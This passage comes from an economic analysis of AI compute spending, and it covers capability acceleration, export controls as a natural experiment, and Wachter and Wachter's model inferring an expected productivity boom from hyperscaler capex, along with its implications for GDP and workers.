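The April date for the acceleration may partly come from the method, which required the old and new trend lines to meet. If capability jumped in September 2024, a steeper line would have to start earlier to reach the new level. September falls just outside the interval for the acceleration, so this may be weaker evidence against the explanation than it seems.

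Results on one capability test are weak evidence for the reasoning explanation. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Labs had not focused their reasoning training on such tasks, whereas more computing power should have helped with many kinds of task. But the test has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so Epoch AI could easily have missed an acceleration.

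#### When new capacity slowed down

Since 2024, new capacity has grown about 2.5-fold a year, half the 2023 rate on a logarithmic scale. If capability followed new capacity with a delay of about a year, capability gains should have slowed in 2025 to around 8 points a year, roughly their pace before the acceleration. Instead, they stayed at about 14 points a year until at least June 2026.

Progress may have sped up again since. Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. The reasoning trend had projected about 168, with a 90% interval of 164–174, so the model was about five months ahead of the trend. Part of the gap could come from the new method of calculating scores. The gap could also be temporary. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suggests that another recent jump may have come from an unusually large increase in training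 compute that labs can't sustain.

The world's new capacity may be the wrong measure for testing whether chips drove the acceleration. OpenAI's own compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025, which could explain why its models kept improving quickly. But OpenAI's disclosures start at the end of 2023, so nobody outside the company can check whether its compute growth sped up before its models' improvement did.

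#### Two labs, two dates

The labs sped up at different times, which makes a single worldwide cause less likely. In November 2026, nostalgebraist pointed out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running series of comments on the forum LessWrong, that the 2024 acceleration was mainly OpenAI's. Anthropic's progress sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025. If the 2023 chip surge had directly caused the change, both labs would probably have sped up at around the same time.

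nostalgebraist suggests that large-scale reasoning training simply reached Anthropic later. METR thinks AI doing research was probably a large part of the cause, but it cited no decisive evidence, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Compute is a third possibility. By the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 500,000 H100-equivalents at a new Amazon campus in Indiana, a large part of its total. Those chips would have had to improve its models almost immediately, though.

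The two explanations for 2024 also overlap, because labs need chips to train and run reasoning models. According to Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, extended thinking makes Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 10–20 times as many tokens. The 2023 chips may have made reasoning models practical, even if a new method determined when progress sped up. This case therefore doesn't show that capability follows chip sales by a year.

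### When capability pays for compute

The 2023 surge in chip spending followed the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Data that start in 2023 rather than 2022 leave out ChatGPT's release, so spending appears to come before the better model.

Anthropic's contracts show the same reverse causation at a single company. Its annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. In April it signed multi-gigawatt deals with Amazon and Google and began renting from CoreWeave. Its compute spending, about $3 billion in the first quarter, reportedly doubled in the second and kept rising in the third. Revenue grew before compute spending did, but the new chips let Anthropic serve more customers, so later data might show compute growing before revenue.

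A forecaster should therefore run the Granger test in both directions. If each series predicts the other, spending can still improve a forecast. But the regression won't measure the effect of an extra dollar of spending unless it also accounts for the revenue and expectations that led to the spending.

Economists had a similar dispute about machinery in the 1990s. *Equipment Investment and Economic Growth* (De Long and Summers, 1991) compared countries between 1960 and 1985. Each extra percentage point of GDP invested in equipment was associated with economic growth about a third of a percentage point faster per year. De Long and Summers argued that the equipment caused the growth, based partly on evidence that equipment was cheap in the countries that bought a lot of it. If growth had caused the purchases, strong demand should have pushed prices up.

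*Is Fixed Investment the Key to Economic Growth?* (Blomström, Lipsey and Zejan, 1996) compared investment and growth over five-year periods in about a hundred countries. It found that fast growth tended to come before high investment, but not the other way round.

Their result doesn't fully refute De Long and Summers, whose claim was about equipment, because it covers all fixed investment, including houses and offices. Investment that follows growth may also help sustain that growth. Still, if growth raises investment, comparing countries over a single long period will exaggerate the effect of investment on growth.

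The same price argument applies to AI. If companies buy more computing power because chips have become cheaper, prices fall as quantities rise, but if they buy more because demand for AI has grown, both rise. Chip rental prices rose in 2026 while the stock of chips kept growing, which suggests that much of the recent growth in compute was a response to demand, although expensive memory may also have raised prices.

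### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

The economist William Nordhaus avoided the question of dates by looking at shares. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), he examined whether computing could make economic growth keep accelerating. That depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily computers and software can replace labour and other capital. In a simple model,

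*information capital's share of income ÷ everything else's share ∝ (relative price of information capital)^(1−σ)*

Suppose the cost-effectiveness of computing improves 30% a year, so its relative price falls 23% a year. If σ is 1.5, the ratio of shares rises about 14% a year, and computing gradually makes up more of the economy. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls about 12% a year, and the work that computers can't do makes up a growing share of total costs.

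Nordhaus ran seven tests of this kind, and five did not support the idea that an acceleration in economic growth is approaching. One of the two that did support it was based on the rising share of information capital in the total capital stock, but extending that trend put the turning point no earlier than about 2100.

His data predate the current boom, so the tests would be worth repeating. But companies have bought many chips for services they haven't yet sold, and those purchases raise information capital's share of the capital stock whether or not computers are replacing labour. The share of income that this capital earns would be more informative. Demirer and colleagues' estimate of how well AI-written code substitutes for human work is 0.25, far below 1, but it covers only part of one industry.

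### Better comparisons

Researchers have tried some stronger designs, but mostly not on compute itself.

| Comparison | Carried out? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Workers given different models at random | Yes, by Merali | Covers short tasks, not whole firms |
| Firms with high and low capex | Yes, for AI adoption | Most users rent their computing power |
| Regions with high and low AI use | Yes, for jobs | Regions differ in other ways |
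| Labs with more and less compute | Partly, at single dates | Few labs, with uncertain figures |
| Data centres with late power connections | Proposal | Labs can rent chips elsewhere |
| Labs affected by export controls | Proposal | Labs can find other chips or methods |

Comparing labs over time would remove much of the shared trend. With quarterly compute figures for five labs over two years, a researcher would have 40 observations instead of eight. The regression could give each quarter its own constant, which would remove anything that helps every lab equally, such as a published research idea. But the labs don't publish such figures. Even OpenAI has disclosed only its year-end power capacity for three years, which was 0.2, 0.6 and 1.9 gigawatts.

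Comparing regions with and without data centres would mostly measure construction and electricity demand, because a data centre in Louisiana serves customers all over the world. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare American states in a way that is closer to what a jobs forecast needs, though they measure use of Claude rather than compute.

Delays in connecting data centres to the grid could serve as a rough experiment. Suppose two labs expect the same amount of new compute, but a faulty electrical transformer holds up one lab's site for six months. If that lab has 20% less compute than planned and its AI sales are 10% lower than the other lab's, each 1% loss of compute reduced sales by about 0.5%. This estimate is valid only if the delay is unrelated to the lab's prospects, and a company might push harder to connect the site of its most promising lab. A lab facing a delay might also rent chips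 from another company, as Anthropic did from xAI.

### Export controls as a natural experiment

Export controls affect many labs at once, and governments impose them for reasons other than one lab's latest results. The basic calculation compares changes between two groups:

*effect = change in Chinese labs' progress − change in American labs' progress*

Earlier controls show why this is hard to interpret. After the United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, Nvidia made the H800, a modified H100 that complied with the rules. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on H800s. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took about a sixth as much compute as GPT-4, yet it scored about seven points higher on the ECI. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so DeepSeek had benefited from more research, and the controls may still have held it back because nobody knows how well it would have done with more chips.

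A new US rule offers another test. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a US licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese labs had used data centres abroad to run Nvidia chips without importing them. The Chinese lab Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access completely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This is only a forecast, and Moonshot may have reason to emphasise the harm.

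Release dates would be a poor way to check whether Moonshot slows down, because the answer depends on which releases count as major. Kimi K2 and Kimi K3 already came out a year apart, in July 2025 and July 2026, with four smaller releases between them. Points gained per year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) are a better measure. Epoch AI scores K2 at 140.6 and K3 at 157.3, a gain of about 17 points in a year. If releases became half as frequent and each brought the same improvement, Moonshot would gain only about eight points in the following year.

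An effect of that size should be visible, but not from a single release. Kimi K3 scored six points above Moonshot's previous best model, so measuring just before or just after a launch could hide most of the effect. Even without a new rule, the gap between the best Chinese and American models fell from almost 11 points in late April 2026 to about five in mid-July, after Kimi K3 came out.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Chinese labs may stockpile chips or switch to Chinese ones, which would make compute seem less important than it is. The chips they give up may go to American labs, which would widen the gap by helping those labs. The Business Times also describes a crackdown on distillation, in which a lab trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. If Chinese labs lose access to both American chips and American models' answers and then progress more slowly, it would be unclear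 which loss was responsible.

A researcher could reduce some of these problems by choosing the measure and the delay before any results arrive. Moonshot probably trained its next release largely on chips it could already use, so that model should belong to the period before the rule. Labs that never relied on foreign data centres would be a useful second comparison group, because the crackdown on distillation also affects them but the chip rule mostly doesn't.

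## Reading spending as evidence of what companies expect

A company that spends $100 billion on data centres presumably expects to earn back more than that. Economists use the term revealed preference for inferring what people believe or want from what they choose to pay for. By this reasoning, the amount companies spend on AI is a minimum for what they expect to earn from it. The companies can still be wrong, and their earnings can differ a lot from what the economy gains.

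### The revenue needed to repay the spending

Suppose a company buys $100 of AI equipment that loses 25% of its value each year, and wants a 15% yearly return. In the first year the equipment has to earn $40, with $25 to cover the lost value and $15 for the return. It is then worth $75, so it has to earn $30 in the second year, $22.50 in the third, and so on. Discounted at 15% a year, these amounts add up to $100. If the equipment sits idle for the first year but still loses value, it has to earn about 50% more in every later year to give the same return.

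For the five largest hyperscalers, subtracting $150 billion a year of ordinary spending leaves AI capex of $76 billion in 2024, $231 billion in 2025 and about $645 billion in 2026. After depreciation, that gives them about $860 billion of AI capital at the end of 2026, which has to earn $344 billion a year. Sales of AI products have to be higher than that, because AI developers have costs besides computing. If compute takes 58% of revenue, as it did at Anthropic in the third quarter of 2026, the products need to bring in about $590 billion a year.

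| Required return | Yearly depreciation | Yearly revenue needed, end of 2026 | Yearly revenue needed, end of 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 15% | $390 billion | $730 billion |
| 15% | 25% | $590 billion | $1,090 billion |
| 25% | 25% | $740 billion | $1,370 billion |

The middle row uses the rates that Wachter and Wachter assume. The last column adds their estimate of 2027 capex.

Actual revenue is far lower for now. Anthropic's was running at about $68 billion a year in the third quarter. Li and Bye estimate that the leading developers' revenue is growing fivefold a year, which would bring their combined revenue to an annual rate of about $200 billion at the end of 2026 and $1 trillion at the end of 2027. The 2026 figure is a third of what the middle row requires for that year, but the 2027 figure is nearly enough. So the companies seem to be betting, roughly, that revenue will keep growing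 fivefold through 2027. If it only tripled that year, it would reach $600 billion, little more than half of what they need.

However, some of the return never appears as AI revenue. Fitzgerald reports that Meta and Google use AI to choose advertisements, and that Amazon says customers who spend more on AI also buy more of its ordinary computing and storage. Companies may also accept losses at first. Meta told investors that its Muse agent takes a lot of computing power to run, and that it expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year.

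### How large a boom would justify it

Wachter and Wachter ask how much more productive AI would have to become for the spending to make sense. They divide the economy into an AI sector and everything else. In each sector,

*output = z^(1−α) × K^α*

where K is capital, z is productivity and α is capital's share of income, which they set at one third. Occasionally the AI sector has a "boom", in which its productivity jumps by a factor of e^ξ. The rest of the economy doesn't change.

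Companies add capital until the last dollar of it earns just enough to cover the required return r and depreciation δ:

*α × (z/K)^(1−α) = r + δ*

If r and δ stay the same, z/K has to stay the same too. The capital that companies want is therefore proportional to productivity, so a company that triples its capital must believe that productivity has tripled.

To apply this, Wachter and Wachter treat 2022 as a normal year in which investment only replaced worn-out capital. The five companies spent $155 billion that year. At 25% depreciation, this means they started with K = 155 ÷ 0.25 = $620 billion. The boom then arrives just before 2024. In the first year companies replace their old worn-out capital and expand to the new level, and in the next three they replace what wears out of the larger stock. Total investment over the four years is

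*I = K × (δ + e^ξ − 1 + 3δ × e^ξ)*

which rearranges to

*e^ξ = (I/K + 1 − δ) ÷ (1 + 3δ)*

Capex from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion. The formula gives (2,452 ÷ 620 + 0.75) ÷ 1.75 = 2.69, so companies are behaving as if AI-sector productivity has risen 2.69-fold. If they had kept spending $155 billion a year, the four-year total would be $620 billion and the formula would give 1, meaning no boom.

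In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment, Productivity Growth* (2026), Jessica Wachter explains that the factor of 2.69 applies only to AI capital, not to the whole economy, and that the companies would need to reach it by 2030 to justify their spending.

It also depends on choices that reasonable people could make differently:

| Change to the calculation | Implied boom |
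|---|---|
| None | 2.69 |
| 2027 spending stays at the 2026 level | 2.4 |
| AI capital loses 15% of its value a year | 2.2 |
| The required return fell from 15% to 10% during the boom | 2.2 |
| Companies expand in 2027 instead of 2024 | 4.0 |
| Only half of 2022 capex was for AI | 4.4 |

The first change matters because 44% of the $2,452 billion is an estimate for 2027. The fifth matters because actual spending rose steeply late in the period, which leaves less time for new equipment to wear out. Wachter and Wachter give a range of 3.4 to 5.0 for versions of this. Small changes in company guidance have little effect on the factor. Each extra $100 billion raises it by about 0.09, so Microsoft's $5 billion cut in October lowered it by less than 0.005.

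In the last row, the factor rises to 4.4 but the effect on GDP stays the same. This row assumes that half of the $155 billion was for warehouses and other ordinary purposes, so the AI sector started with $310 billion of capital. Taking the same $77.5 billion out of each later year leaves $2,142 billion of investment. The effect on GDP doesn't change because the boom is larger but the sector is smaller. In this model, the gain in GDP depends on how much companies spend above the 2022 level, regardless of how they divided that year's spending.

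### From the boom to GDP

In Wachter and Wachter's calibration, the AI sector produced 3.1% of output before the boom. Its expansion to 2.69 times its original size adds 3.1% × 1.69, or 5.2 points of GDP. A small allowance for later booms brings this to 5.4 points by 2030, which they call the moderate scenario. They then assume a 50% chance of another boom of the same size in 2029, and again in 2030.

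| Scenario | Further booms | Assumed chance | AI sector's share of output | Extra GDP by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8.0% | 5.4 points |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19.0% | 19.7 points |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 38.7% | 58.2 points |

(Their introduction gives about 40 points for the top scenario, which conflicts with the 58 in their abstract and results.)

The average across the three scenarios is about 26 points, but only about 5 of those come from the investment data. The rest comes from assuming a 50% chance of another boom each year. If that chance were 10%, the average would fall to 8.5 points. Wachter and Wachter chose 50% because it makes the outcome as uncertain as possible. But a forecaster who has no idea how likely a boom is could also pick 10%, and the investment data would not contradict it.

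| Input | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Capex for 2022–2025 | Company accounts |
| Capex for 2026 | Company guidance, and analysts' figures for Microsoft |
| Capex for 2027 | Wachter and Wachter's estimate from contracts and leases |
| Normal investment in 2022, 25% depreciation, 15% return, capital's share of one third | Assumptions |
| Chance and size of booms in 2029 and 2030 | Assumptions |
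| 4% yearly chance of a boom after 2030 | Share prices, with further assumptions |

Even the 5-point gain depends partly on assumptions. The sector's 3.1% starting share of output comes from assuming, not measuring, that AI capital earns 40% a year before depreciation and that these earnings are a third of the sector's income. Data centres probably take more than a third. If capital received 58% of the income, the same as compute's share of Anthropic's revenue, the sector would have started at about 1.8% of output and the gain would be about 3 points.

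The 4% chance of a boom after 2030 is even less well supported. The S&P 500 pays dividends of about 1.06% of its price, so investors who want a real return of about 8% must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. Wachter and Wachter set the chance of a boom so that the AI sector grows at that rate. This applies a growth rate for the whole stock market to one sector. It also leaves out share buybacks, which would let investors earn the same return with slower growth. This assumption is the main reason the extra GDP in the moderate scenario rises to an average of 30 points by 2050.

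### Acemoglu's estimate and GATE

Acemoglu used a task-based approach to estimate a gain of about 0.7 points in total factor productivity (TFP) over ten years. Wachter and Wachter's 5-point gain is in GDP, which includes what the extra capital produces, while TFP excludes it. Their description of the gain as an order of magnitude above such estimates therefore compares different measures. With capital held fixed, their boom raises the AI sector's output 1.93-fold, which adds about 3 points to GDP. That is still about four times Acemoglu's figure, in less time. Either AI can do many more tasks profitably than Acemoglu assumed, or the companies are spending too much.

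Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) gives a much higher answer because it addresses a different question. It simulates an economy in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. An imaginary planner chooses the level of investment that makes households as well off as possible over time. By default, the planner is certain that AI will eventually be able to do every task.

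*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports that the planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025. The five hyperscalers' total capital spending that year was about 1.5% of that amount. The planner would invest this much because the world pays workers about $50 trillion a year and full automation would let AI do much of their work, so achieving it even slightly earlier would be worth an enormous amount.

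When Epoch AI released the model, it listed an investment of nearly $20 trillion a year among the model's "unrealistic predictions". Potlogea and Ho tried having the planner assume a 50% chance that AI could never do more than 30% of tasks, and also reduced the payoff from research. Investment fell from 24% of world output to about 15%, still far more than companies spend. They couldn't identify the main cause of the gap, but thought the result was at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI.

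That reading seems generous. GATE's prediction of investment is off by a factor of more than 60, and a mistake in the model is a more likely explanation than a mistake by nearly every investor. If investors had shared GATE's default assumptions and could have captured the gains, they would have spent far more than they did, so their actual spending is evidence that few of them expected full automation soon.

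### Whose expectations are these?

Very few companies account for the spending, but optimism about AI is more widespread. Economists Aakash Kalyani and Huiyu Li measured that optimism in US public companies' quarterly calls with investors for the San Francisco Fed's *Is Optimism for Artificial Intelligence Boosting Investment?* (2026). In the sentences that mention AI, they subtracted the number of negative words from the number of positive words, then divided the result by the total number of sentences in the call. They classed a company as "AI-positive" if its score was more than one standard deviation above the 2012–2025 average. Almost a quarter of companies met that threshold by the third quarter of 2025.

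Investment by AI-positive companies grew about 25 percentage points faster than investment by other companies in the first three quarters of 2025. Since early 2024, AI-positive companies have accounted for all the growth in capital spending by public companies, while the combined spending of the rest fell slightly. But the largest 1% of companies accounted for 10 of the 11 percentage points that AI-positive companies added to growth in 2025, and most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta. Many other AI-positive companies didn't raise their investment much.

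Capex figures may still indirectly reflect smaller companies' optimism, because those companies rent computing from the large ones. Even so, a forecaster should treat the total as roughly four or five opinions, formed by people who watch the same customers and each other. Executives' optimistic language adds little to that, because they have good reason to sound positive about money they have already committed.

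Unlike public statements, spending uses up a company's cash. Fitzgerald calculates that the four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was $62 billion in the 12 months to September 2026, down 70% from a year earlier. It was negative at Amazon, Google and Meta in the latest quarter. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that its cloud business could grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, which would almost double that business's revenue in two years. Wachter and Wachter's formula gives an implied boom of 2.0 for Amazon alone, so in this case the spending supports what Jassy has said publicly but adds little new information.

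### Bubbles, races and other motives

Companies may be too optimistic, as they were with fibre-optic cables in the late 1990s. Wachter and Wachter accept this possibility and describe their result as the boom that managers believe has happened. Jessica Wachter defended their approach on The Capitol Forum's call by arguing that the largest American companies have invested quite successfully over the past 20 years. Her interviewer, Teddy Downey, replied that many of them grew by buying competitors and that Meta's own large projects had mostly failed. The companies' record is weak evidence either way because those that invested badly enough are no longer among the largest.

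A moderate mistake would hurt investors much more than GDP. Suppose companies build for a 2.69-fold boom and the true boom is 1.5-fold. About 44% of their AI capital would be surplus, and in Wachter and Wachter's model the owners would earn about 2% a year instead of 15%. Yet GDP would be about 2.5 points higher while the surplus equipment lasted, and about 1.5 points higher after it wore out.

Companies could also overspend without any of them being wrong about the technology. In a race where the winner takes most of the market, they may build for market shares that add up to more than 100%. Desired capital is proportional to productivity in the model, so if the expected shares add up to 150%, the boom consistent with the companies' spending is 2.69 ÷ 1.5, or about 1.8.

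Wachter and Wachter reply by applying the formula to each company separately, as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied boom is 2.0 for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, which started from a very low base. These figures are all large, but they don't answer the objection, because a company that expects to take its rivals' customers would also expand, and its expected sales would appear in the formula as higher productivity.

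Circular financing raises a different problem, because when a supplier lends its customer the money for a purchase, the spending is partly the supplier's bet on its own business. Manufacturers, chiefly Nvidia, financed some of the equipment that CoreWeave added, and the amount grew 12.5-fold in 2025. By the end of March 2026, Alphabet had more than $70 billion of guarantees and similar support in place for other companies' infrastructure. But the four companies that Fitzgerald follows still had cash left after a full year of capex, so together they could have paid for it from their own businesses. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue also more than covered its compute bill. Circular financing can't explain most of the spending so far, though it may matter more as companies run out of cash.

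The most serious objection may be that some of the spending protects existing profits. Suppose a search company earns $100 billion a year and expects to lose $20 billion of it to rivals if it has no AI. It should be willing to pay up to $20 billion a year to prevent that, enough to cover $50 billion of data centres at an annual cost of 40%. Its profits don't rise and it gains no new customers, but under Wachter and Wachter's formula the $50 billion would count as a response to higher productivity. The spending is evidence only that the company expects to be better off than if it had not invested.

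AI can still be useful when spending on it is defensive, since a company has something to fear only if its customers would leave for a better product. But the benefit may go to people who use a free search engine, and GDP would include little of it. The defensive explanation fits advertising businesses better than cloud businesses, which rent most of their new capacity to paying customers.

The estimate would be too low if companies spend less than their beliefs about the technology justify. This could happen because managers are cautious, because a company limits supply to keep prices high, or because it can't get enough chips or power. A company that expects the government to rescue it might instead spend too much, and Jessica Wachter confirmed that their model leaves this out. Nobody has measured the combined effect, so the 2.69 is best read as a rough measure of what a few companies hope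 to earn.

### Why profits don't show what happens to workers

Even an accurate forecast of a data centre's revenue would not show how AI will affect jobs. Two accounting firms might each pay $1 million a year for AI. One dismisses 20 people who cost $75,000 each and saves $1.5 million. The other keeps everyone, takes on more clients and earns an extra $1.5 million before paying for the AI. The data centre's owner would receive the same revenue from both firms.

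Wachter and Wachter's model can't fill this gap, because it fixes the division of income in advance. Their slides show the AI sector producing $2,040 billion a year in the moderate scenario, with $680 billion going to the owners of capital. The other two-thirds goes to labour only because the model sets capital's share at one third. The model also assumes that wages adjust without friction and has no unemployment. Jessica Wachter said on the call that the paper isn't meant to answer who will benefit.

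GATE has a more direct link to workers, since most of the planner's reward comes from having AI do tasks that people now do for pay. Even so, wages in the model don't have to fall immediately. Epoch AI assumes that tasks depend on one another, so the work AI can't yet do limits everything else and becomes more valuable. By default, people in the model also move to that work without difficulty, which may not be true of real workers.

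Investors' losses wouldn't settle the question either. If companies build too many data centres, the price of AI should fall, and employers could then afford to automate more work and give AI tools to many more of their staff. The largest effects on jobs, whether gains or losses, could therefore come after a crash in AI shares.
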